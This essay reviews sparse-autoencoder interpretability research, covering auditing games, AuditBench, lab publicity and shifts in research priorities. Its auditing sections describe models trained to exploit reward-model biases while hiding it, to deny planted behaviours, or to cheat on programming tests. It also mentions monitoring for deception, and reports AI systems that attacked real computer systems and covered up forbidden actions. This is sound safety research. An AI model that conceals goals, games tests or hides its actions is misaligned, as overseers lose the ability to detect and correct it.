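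Nanda had praised SAEs for suggesting unexpected explanations, but another researcher in the discussion with Marks said it was still unclear whether SAEs do this better than methods that don't require access to a model's internals or expensive training.

Marks himself estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unexpected problems. He saw more value in cases where people know what worries them but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. Its answers would be the same whenever the two beliefs agree, and examples where they reliably differ can be hard to find.

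In earlier work, Marks and his coauthors used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's occupations. They did this without any data that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but still expected the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

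### An auditing game

In early 2025, Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to test whether investigators could discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have 52 strange biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Anthropic then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model.

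| Team | What it could use | Researcher-hours | Found the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data and SAEs | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights, training data and SAEs | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no SAEs | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | No |

One researcher got the fastest result by giving the model a sentence that described the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviors. After inspecting almost 200 of the most active features, the researcher found one that responded to the preferences of reward models. The text that activated it most strongly came from the invented documents, which made up only 1 in 10,000 documents in the main training collection.

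Anthropic had planned one team with SAEs, but split it in two after this researcher finished in 90 minutes. The remaining members took three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. Team 4's failure doesn't show that SAEs were necessary either, because that team also had no training data.

Anthropic later found a method that needs far fewer resources and could have worked. It used a small, unrelated language model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence. One of the invented documents came 20th in the results. SAEs succeeded in some cases where this kind of search failed, including one that started from a recipe with unexplained chocolate. The team concluded that interpretability could in principle help with audits, but that they needed more blind experiments to know whether it does in practice.

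In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model that outsiders can use to test auditing methods.

### Features in pre-release assessments

Anthropic has also used SAE features to examine models before release, and it describes such assessments in the system cards it publishes alongside new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" became stronger over that period. These features were also active when researchers tried to trick the model into committing blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

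A simple steering vector worked at least as well for this purpose, so the SAE's more distinctive contribution was showing which concepts had changed during training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes SAE features as one of several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The others include activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic examined problems such as misreporting tool results and unexpectedly switching languages. It also looked at emotion-related features during what it calls "answer thrashing", when the model wavers between answers as it reasons.

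Anthropic also used SAE features to assess Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that assessment, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from training and used the features to look for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers). Another page of the summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

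These cases show that people who assess production models find SAEs worth using. They are weaker evidence that SAEs work better than the alternatives, because nobody knows which problems Anthropic missed in the real models it investigated.

### Too many features to read

In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson described reading features over a long conversation as "unwieldy". An SAE produces a separate set of active features for every token, so even a short transcript can have thousands or millions of feature activations to interpret. Many of these concern syntax or particular words rather than safety. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic narrowed the search by comparing contrasting prompts, but this did not solve the problem.

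Der and his coauthors tried averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, then training an SAE to reconstruct the average. If 50 features are active per token, an ordinary SAE gives 50,000 activations for a 1,000-token turn, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same sparsity gives 50.

They used a million conversations to train one SAE of each kind, taking the activations from halfway through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about arithmetic and digits. The turn-averaged SAE's most active feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

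Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two SAEs. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from a set of ten only 74% of the time with those features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones. Averaging seems to make the general character of a conversation easier to see but lose some of the detail. Neither test compared the features with simply having a language model read the conversation.

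### What a fair test of discovery requires

In a fair test, investigators must look for a problem in a model that only the experimenters know about. The investigators should have the same skill and time with and without SAEs, and should also try strong alternatives that require few resources. The test must include enough models and repeated attempts that one lucky discovery cannot decide the result. The experimenters should also plant problems in several ways, because any one way might favor a particular method.

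Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, came closest to such a test. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. They used two methods to instill each behavior and two to train the models not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated the models. It could always talk to the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model in each of 13 setups, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

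The SAE tool listed the most active features on 50 general prompts, after removing positions where the features had no common theme. It helped little on any type of model. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time by conversation alone, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second language model to write many openings, which the altered model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This method needs no access to a model's activations.

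The SAE did help with one model that opposed AI regulation. The agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts without the SAE and in 8 with it, after seeing features about AI governance and asking about policy. But three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and never identified the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a more capable investigator might do better with the SAE, but it might also make better use of the other tools.

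The SAE itself may have been a disadvantage. Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama model, so it could not have learned features that the new training created. In Anthropic's auditing game, by contrast, the SAEs were trained on data that included the invented documents. A stronger test would train a new SAE for each altered model and count the extra work when comparing methods.

Sheshadri and colleagues also warned that narrow training can leave unusually clear traces, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that develop naturally. And they told their agent that there was a hidden behavior to look for, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is one. A real model's problem may also be one that no experimenter would have thought to plant.

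## What drew money and researchers to the method?

A rush of SAE research followed the 2024 Claude and GPT-4 results, but those results probably did more to make the method famous than to start the work on it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and many people outside those companies were already working on SAEs before May 2024. By then, a venture capital firm had also told legislators that the black-box problem was solved.

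### One newspaper article and its echoes

The New York Times published an article about the research by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, on the same day as the Claude paper. Roose began with the problem the research was meant to solve, which is that nobody, including the people who build them, really knows how large language models work. A Bing chatbot had behaved strangely in a conversation with him the year before, and not even top executives at Microsoft could tell him with any certainty why. He added that this lack of understanding is a major reason some researchers fear powerful AI could threaten humanity. His explanation let readers who had never heard of an autoencoder see why the work might matter.

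The article's claims were fairly cautious. Its headline said AI's black boxes had become "a little less mysterious", and the summary said researchers "claim to have found clues". Stephen Casper thought Anthropic had oversold its work but credited the article with discussing the limitations. In *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the coverage reasonably accurate but worried that it made the result look like more progress than it was.

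Several other outlets relied on Roose's reporting. The Star, in Malaysia, reprinted his article two days later as *AI’s black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024). The most hopeful passage in GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* relies on a quotation from the *Times*, in which Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, compared the research to the basic knowledge of how people work that has helped cure diseases. GZERO Media took this as a sign that AI companies would "soon have much more control over their creations".

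Roose also co-hosts the *Times* podcast *Hard Fork* with Casey Newton. Joshua Batson, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, was a guest on the episode *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check* (2024). The episode opened with Google's new AI search summaries, which had recommended eating a small rock every day and putting glue on pizza. Roose later introduced Anthropic's research as "a breakthrough in understanding how large language models work".

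Some writers focused on the research itself. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, called the work a significant breakthrough and explained to a general audience how a model's activation can be a sum of features. He emphasized the model's size, since much earlier work had used models like GPT-2 that were too small for real applications. Lee thought the research could lead to tools for detecting misbehavior, or "perhaps even" preventing it, but noted that much about how models represent words was still unknown.

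Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote of "big advances" in the field and had fun with Golden Gate Claude. When he asked it to name a pet pelican, it first suggested Golden Gate. Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels involved pouring warm chocolate over the bridge.

### Anthropic's own publicity

Anthropic made bolder claims in its publicity than in its paper. In an information sheet titled "Mapping the mind of a large language model", it wrote that amplifying or dampening features could change a model's behavior "in a very precise way". Its announcement of the demo, *Golden Gate Claude*, described millions of concepts found in Claude's "mind".

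Templeton and colleagues wrote in the paper that they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering a model, and that they and others should be careful about making strong claims. Their experiments did not measure how precisely the features steered the model. Anthropic measured this five months later and found that steering with a feature often changed the model's answers on subjects other than the feature's own.

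The company's online catalogue also included 1,000 randomly chosen features from each of the three SAEs, so skeptical readers could check what a typical feature looked like. Mowshowitz counted this as evidence against cherry-picking, though he thought the overall presentation put "the best possible foot forward". One of his readers remembered clicking on a feature soon after the release and seeing only a job advertisement.

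Mowshowitz also agreed with Neel Nanda that many people reacting to the May 2024 paper didn't know the earlier research, including Anthropic's own, and so found the results more surprising than they should have. Specialists had been following this line of research since at least autumn 2023.

### The claim that the black box was solved

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, made the most consequential exaggeration about interpretability. Lovely's *Lies and deception* traces it to a November 2023 open letter to President Biden, in which the firm claimed that the "black box" nature of AI models had been "resolved". The firm repeated the claim in written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee.

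On December 6, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". He was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI. He reasoned that heavy regulation is unnecessary because anyone can inspect open-source software, so thousands of people will find its flaws.

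The black-box problem is a serious objection to that argument. Programmers can read published code, but a model's published weights are billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read, so thousands of people could examine them and still miss a dangerous flaw. Casado's comparison with ordinary software therefore depended on the problem having been solved.

None of these statements can have come from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which Anthropic published more than five months after the Senate forum. The Lords committee's report also came out before the paper, by February 5, 2024, the date of SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

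The claim may have come from publicity about Anthropic's 2023 paper, which appeared the month before the letter to Biden, but the timing is the only evidence of a connection, because Casado named no research in his statement. The paper covered only a tiny one-layer model, and Anthropic, though optimistic in its announcement, came nowhere near claiming that anyone had solved the problem.

Other people drew the same conclusion from the 2023 paper. Mowshowitz describes a "super viral" thread about it whose author declared that the hard problem was solved and that artificial general intelligence would be safe. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense", but thought Anthropic's presentation had made such mistakes easier, even though Chris Olah and other researchers were careful in their comments. He judged a16z far more harshly, accusing it of lying to the House of Lords.

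Lovely reports that the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team called the firm's claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later retracted the claim, but months afterward he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline. By then a16z was campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter to Biden, said he had not proofread it. Neither Casado nor the firm responded to Lovely's request for comment.

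It is hard to tell whether the claim persuaded anyone. The Lords committee recommended that Britain move away from a narrow focus on AI safety, and it warned about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Casado also warned the Senate about regulatory capture. But people can hold both views without believing that anyone can interpret a neural network.

The episode also does little to explain why SAE research attracted money. A legislator or donor who believed a16z would have had less reason to fund more interpretability research, since the firm said the work was already done.

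### The laboratories had already committed

In April 2024, a month before the Claude paper, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Its team had 17 people, about a third of the total. It had hired ten people during 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially in 2024 and into 2025. One of the team's three main groups worked on dictionary learning, and the other two worked on attention and circuits.

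These hiring plans could have been a response to the scaling result, but they cannot have been a response to the press coverage or the demo. Anthropic's researchers knew how the work was going before anyone else did, and in the same set of notes they reported training SAEs with several million features on models of various sizes without problems. The experiment's success and its announcement may therefore have influenced hiring at different times, and only the announcement could have influenced people outside the company.

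Researchers began to gather around the method early. Hoagy Cunningham, a member of the Anthropic team, is one example. He was the lead author of the 2023 paper from outside Anthropic on SAEs for the small Pythia models. By April 2024 he was writing for Anthropic's research notes, and he was an author of the Claude paper published the following month.

Google DeepMind's researchers were also working on SAEs before Anthropic published its paper. In that paper, Templeton and colleagues cite the gated SAE that DeepMind's team designed to reduce shrinkage and the team's experiments on steering with SAE features. OpenAI published its GPT-4 results sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, too soon for the paper to have prompted the project.

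Anthropic was interested in interpretability before it began working on SAEs. In his history of the field, Amodei describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a "truly systematic research program" to understand how neural networks work internally. Amodei admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his account. But if he is roughly right, Anthropic would probably have funded a large interpretability team even if SAEs had not worked, though perhaps not one with a group devoted to dictionary learning.

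### A flurry of work on small models

Researchers outside the large companies also became interested. According to Templeton and colleagues, the 2023 papers on SAEs "created significant excitement" and led to a "flurry of work". In their survey, they cite 13 projects that appeared within about eight months.

| What the project did | Number cited |
|---|---|
| Reduced shrinkage | 2 |
| Trained SAEs with a different measure of reconstruction | 1 |
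| Applied SAEs to a game-playing model, image models or attention layers | 4 |
| Examined whether SAEs merge separate concepts into one feature | 2 |
| Studied the reconstruction error | 2 |
| Released open SAEs for GPT-2 | 2 |

The true number was higher, since the survey was brief and its authors said that only a dedicated review could cover the literature properly. At least five of the 13 were posts on the forum LessWrong rather than formal papers. This kind of work was widely accessible because small models were free to download and training an SAE on one took little computing power.

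Not everyone in this group was enthusiastic about the method. Robert_AIZI, who later criticized the Claude paper, trained SAEs on a model that plays the board game Othello and reported that they found only 9 of the 180 features he was looking for. The number of projects therefore measures attention to the method rather than researchers' confidence in it.

Researchers could also have good reasons to use SAEs without being convinced by the theory behind them. Tom Henighan, the corresponding author of the Claude paper, argued this in Anthropic's April notes, using an example from physics. Scientists once believed that heat was a weightless substance called caloric, which flowed from hot objects to cold ones. Sadi Carnot used this mistaken idea to work out principles of steam engines that physicists still accept. Henighan thought researchers might well disprove the superposition hypothesis, but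 that work based on it could still produce lasting results.

Anthropic also encouraged others to take up its ideas. In the same notes, Olah and three colleagues proposed an SAE that would learn from a model's activations and from how features affect the model's output. They didn't expect to return to the idea for several months and suggested it could be "an interesting subject for someone else". This gave students and independent researchers a ready-made problem from one of the best-known teams in the field.

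Templeton and colleagues also asked in the Claude paper which features are active when a user tricks a model into misbehaving, and whether features could reveal that further training had made a model more likely to cause harm. OpenAI's researchers studied the second question in their 2025 work on GPT-4o, but they already had their own SAEs and might have thought of it without Anthropic's help.

### What outsiders could use

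"Scaling Monosemanticity" gave outside researchers a reason to take SAEs seriously, but they could not run experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet or its SAEs because Anthropic did not release them. OpenAI did release its code and its SAEs for GPT-2 small.

Google DeepMind's release was more useful for work on newer models. Its Gemma Scope SAEs, for the open model Gemma 2, made possible much of the later research on what features can and cannot do. The studies of absorption and sensitivity used them, as did AxBench. Arad and colleagues later challenged AxBench's results using one of the same models. The AuditBench experiments used an SAE from the startup Goodfire.

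These releases spared each group from training its own SAE, and they let different groups test one another's claims on the same features. They account for outsiders' choice of experiments much better than the Claude paper does. They don't explain why DeepMind and Goodfire thought open SAEs were worth making, or why so many people wanted to use them. The 2024 scaling results may be part of the reason, but DeepMind was designing new SAEs before Anthropic published its results.

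Much of the research with the open SAEs was critical of the method. Feature absorption and the SAEs' poor scores on AxBench both counted against it. The free tools may have attracted skeptics as well as supporters, in which case some of the growing literature consists of tests of the supporters' claims.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Goodfire also provides the clearest sign of how much companies came to value interpretability. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had explored buying it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic had already invested in the startup, so the two companies that trained the largest SAEs in 2024 were both interested in the same outside company.

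That figure is a price OpenAI considered for a whole company, so it doesn't measure the market value of SAEs, and OpenAI is not known to have paid it. The talks also covered a possible partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that people can often understand neurons directly, which would remove one of the main reasons for training SAEs.

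OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to look for help, since its staff were investigating the security breaches during the talks. A company in that position needs to know why its models behave as they do, and may not care much which method explains it.

That November, OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The choice reflected a general demand for outside scrutiny and came two and a half years after the Claude paper. By then Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given SAEs a lower priority, so interest in interpretability could grow while interest in SAEs fell.

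### Separating the causes

Anthropic opened the demo two days after the *Times* article, so the demo cannot have caused the first wave of coverage. But it gave people something to try and share. Lee called Golden Gate Claude "hilarious" and used it to explain the research.

The demo also suggested products. Mowshowitz imagined sliders for humor and brevity, game characters with adjustable personalities, and software that measures a meeting's mood from a recording. He thought steering would be "absolutely super practically useful". Later tests found that prompting usually changes a model's behavior better than steering does, so if the demo drew developers or investors to SAEs for steering, it drew them to a relatively weak use of the method.

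The effect of the scaling result is hard to separate from the effect of Anthropic's reputation. Only Anthropic could run the experiment on Claude, so the evidence that SAEs worked on a commercial model came with the company's name, its publicity and an article in a leading newspaper. The reaction to a similar result from an unknown university group, on a large open model and without publicity, would have shown how much of the interest was in the science.

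Comparing OpenAI's paper with Anthropic's only partly shows what drew people to SAEs. OpenAI's paper reported a similar result and came with better tools for outsiders, but OpenAI was at least as famous as Anthropic, and its paper appeared while people were still talking about Claude. Someone who took up SAEs that summer could have been responding to either paper, to the free code or to two leading companies' use of the same method.

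The job market may have mattered as much as any single result. The field had about 50 full-time positions, a third of them at Anthropic, so anyone who hoped for a career in it had a practical reason to learn the method Anthropic was using and hiring for. That incentive existed before May 2024, though the publicity made more people aware of it. It did not depend on whether SAEs would turn out to be the best way to understand a model.

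## Was it wise to follow the large laboratories?

In mid-2024, a student or independent researcher had good reasons to work on SAEs, whether or not they would prove as useful as hoped. But many people then spent about a year improving SAEs before anyone had thoroughly compared them with simpler methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since changed direction in different ways.

### The reasons to follow

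Only a company with its own large model could test whether SAEs worked at that scale. Outsiders had to rely on what Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish, and they still do. When Goodfire reported in 2026 that people can often read neurons directly, testingthewaters regretted that nobody outside the laboratories could tell whether this held for models with secret designs.

The laboratories also published much of what they had learned. In April, a month before the Claude paper, Anthropic's interpretability website, the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024), carried a detailed note by Jack Lindsey and four colleagues on how to divide compute when training an SAE. The same issue advertised jobs, so a newcomer could learn the method from Anthropic's notes and then apply to work there.

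The three expert teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind did not settle on SAEs independently, so their agreement was weaker evidence for the method than some newcomers may have thought. OpenAI had built on Anthropic's work, and DeepMind's team took up SAEs in the hope that they would provide a readable version of any activation. That hope was a good reason to try the method, but it was untested, and anyone who copied the decision was relying on it too.

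### What the concentration cost

Wiblin wrote that mechanistic interpretability had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds, amid "enormous hype". That figure covers the whole field, so it doesn't show how many researchers worked on SAEs.

Nanda's team spent months improving reconstruction metrics that he later called "pretty mediocre". He described the team's thinking at the time as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". In its December 2025 retrospective, Google DeepMind's team admitted "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research and said it believed it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks.

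By the end of 2024, researchers had published very few tests of SAEs on such tasks. AxBench came out in January 2025, 15 months after Anthropic's paper on the one-layer model. Prompting and difference in means, two of the methods that beat SAEs at steering, were already familiar, and researchers could have run a smaller comparison on an open model much earlier.

Enthusiasm made weak comparisons easier to accept. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that promising results had "initially tricked" them, and that the improvements disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. This discouraged them because, they wrote, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" They kept looking, but a team with the same hopes and less time might have published the promising results.

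Some basic checks came even later. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this data, so these percentages are not estimates for SAEs trained on Claude. But they show that an SAE can score fairly well on reconstruction and still miss nearly all the features it is supposed to find. Researchers did not need a commercial model to discover this, and Conjecture had already tested SAEs on artificial data in 2022.

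### DeepMind lowers the priority of SAEs

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team would do less fundamental research on SAEs, at least for now. Their SAEs had just done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They called this result disheartening but said it would not have changed their plans by itself.

The overall pattern worried the team more. Other groups had reported poor results with SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a text was a regular expression, a search pattern that programmers use. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat the alternatives should not be so hard to find.

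Smith and colleagues also doubted that researchers could fix all of the method's known flaws, including absorption and poor sensitivity. They concluded that SAEs and related methods were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon", and might never be one. They thought the field's large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed capable of transforming the rest of interpretability. Since this now looked less likely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

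This was a judgment about how much effort SAEs deserved, and the team said it was not giving up on them. It still expected them to help investigate mysterious failures, and it might return to them if researchers solved some of the main problems. It also warned that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones. The Matryoshka SAE was encouraging because a fairly small change to the training loss seemed to reduce absorption substantially. The team wanted future work to address flaws like absorption, or to reduce the compute needed to train SAEs, rather than further improve the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

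DeepMind's researchers planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how training changes a model. In the team's list of posts, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, a hiring notice for *applied* interpretability appears just before the announcement about SAEs. Anyone who had specialized in SAEs hoping to join the team now had a reason to learn other skills.

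By December 2025, the team thought it was "much easier to have massive impact" by studying reasoning models than SAEs, partly because fewer people had explored reasoning models. This argument applies even if SAEs are a good method, because a good method also offers fewer easy discoveries once many people are working on it.

### Anthropic traces circuits

Anthropic extended its SAE research in the same month with work on circuit tracing. This work used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers use the resulting features to build an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature influenced the others and the model's answer.

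Jack Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They found that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. This finding goes beyond a catalogue of features because it describes a step in the model's reasoning.

DeepMind said its pessimism extended to transcoders. Two of the leading teams therefore made opposite decisions about the same family of methods in the same month, so outsiders could no longer follow both.

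### Translating activations into text

Attribution graphs and SAE features still take expertise to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says these tools have taught the company "a great deal" but "don't speak for themselves".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented a method that describes activations in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer generates a description of an activation, and the reconstructor predicts the original activation from that description alone.

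For an activation **h** and a description *z*, where R(z) is the reconstructor's output, training minimizes the average of:

loss = ‖**h** − R(z)‖²

This is also the first term of the SAE loss. In the Golden Gate Bridge example above, the verbalizer might describe the activation (2.1, 1.2, 1.5) as "a sentence about a bridge in San Francisco". If the reconstructor turned this into (2.0, 1.2, 1.6), the loss would be 0.02, the same as the SAE's squared error. If the description mentioned only a bridge, the reconstructor might return (2.0, 0, 0), and the loss would be 3.70. The verbalizer therefore learns to include the information needed to reconstruct the activation.

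The loss doesn't require the description to make sense to people. To get readable text, the team first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to better reconstructions, with a penalty to keep the verbalizer's writing from changing too much. Reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% by the end.

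The two parts might have learned to use a code hidden in ordinary sentences. To check, the team reordered the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the explanation | A few active features from a fixed list | A few short paragraphs |
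| Labels needed for training | None | None, apart from the summaries used at the start |
| Work needed to read it | Someone must find out what each feature means | Anyone can read it directly |
| Computation per activation | Two small layers | Text generation by a full-sized language model |
| Characteristic error | Missing concepts and misleading labels | Invented details |

NLAs also share the SAE's basic problem that training rewards accurate reconstruction, but researchers want true explanations. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighboring tokens.

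Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text by reading it, but they needed other methods, including SAEs, to check claims about what the model was thinking. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this.

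NLAs also helped the team find the cause of a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

The best evidence that NLAs improve on earlier tools comes from the model with a hidden objective that Anthropic had used in its auditing game. AI agents with an NLA found the source of the problem more often than agents using the baselines, and they could succeed without the training data, which every successful team in the original game had. Gains on other tests were sometimes small. For example, training raised the score for Opus 4.6 on one classification test from 83% to 86%. The researchers also noted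 that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests.

Anthropic has also continued to develop other methods. In October 2026, it described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which it had introduced earlier that year. The lens estimates how small changes at a layer affect later parts of the model, and uses this to show which concepts the layer represents. Once researchers have computed it, the lens is a single linear map for each layer, which makes it much simpler than an NLA.

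### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. SAEs and circuit tracing were part of that plan. The team now focuses on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

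Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic monitors deployed models with systems built on tools that do this, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense.

He also gave reasons that have little to do with the strengths of any method. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misbehavior harder to catch by reading what they write. He cited Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and an OpenAI report on GPT-6 Astra. Claude and other AI systems had also misbehaved seriously, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed people who could investigate the causes.

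None of these reasons requires Anthropic to give up SAEs. In June, Anthropic had called them "a valuable tool" in its research notes, and researchers in its fellowship program were still developing new versions. The team also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalize. Complete understanding is no longer its main focus, but Lindsey did not say that it was impossible.

Researchers outside the large laboratories would have less reason to copy this shift than they had to adopt SAEs in 2024. Anthropic has production models to monitor and incidents to investigate, while most university groups have neither. If those groups also moved to short-term safety work, few people would be left to pursue the long-term questions that Leo Gao still considers important.

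### A reasonable bet?

In 2024, SAEs looked more promising than the main alternative, studying neurons directly. Cammarata recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic's 2023 results for neurons had been just as discouraging. If SAEs had worked as well as people hoped, they would have helped with almost every other problem in the field, so they were worth trying even if success was unlikely.

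The disappointing results were also more convincing because so many people had worked on SAEs. If only a few had, defenders of the method could have blamed poor engineering. By 2025 that excuse was weak, because two years of new designs had not made SAEs measurably better at detecting concepts.

The work also left behind tools and experienced researchers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring how models work internally, now hosts natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced this collaboration with Anthropic, together with "more SAEs", in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Chanin had led the research on absorption. Two researchers who had criticized SAEs also went on to work with the large laboratories. Subhash Kantamneni, whose tests found little advantage for SAEs, became a lead author of Anthropic's paper on NLAs, and Josh Engels, who worked with him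 on those tests, is a coauthor of Google DeepMind's retrospective.

A harsher view is that the field deferred too much to a few admired people. In a comment on DeepMind's retrospective, a longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability criticized the community's "genius worship culture", naming Chris Olah, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, so the criticism was not just hindsight. But those doubts were about mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and gave a researcher in 2024 no reason to choose linear probes or neurons over SAEs.

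Stephen Casper's predictions are better evidence that people could have known. Before the Claude paper came out, he had named useful tests that he did not expect it to include. People could see that the tests were missing without knowing that SAEs would do badly on such tests.

The tests would also have taken little work compared with the amount they might have redirected. Suppose 50 people are working on a method, and a fair comparison would take five people six months, or 2.5 person-years. If a bad result led all 50 to switch to something better six months sooner, it would redirect 25 person-years of work, so the comparison would be worth running if it had more than a one-in-ten chance of doing so. DeepMind's team changed course only after several negative results, so a convincing answer would have taken more work. Four such comparisons would take 10 person-years and would need more than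 a 40% chance of causing the same switch.

This is a strong argument for testing earlier, but a weaker one for working on something else. Many of the people who took up SAEs could have spent part of their time on baselines while still studying them, as the researchers who ran the tests of early 2025 did.

### What would settle the argument

Nobody can rerun 2024 to see whether spreading researchers over more methods would have worked better, but Cammarata's account suggests that they neglected a good idea. He says that an explanation he now considers central, that neurons grow from one job into related ones, first appeared in a "forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper he worked on. But his recent results, like Goodfire's, also rely on newer models and better tools. One test would be to study the neurons of open models from 2024 using only the tools available then. If this gave similar results,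 the neglect delayed progress, and if it failed, neuron research probably had to wait for newer models or better tools.

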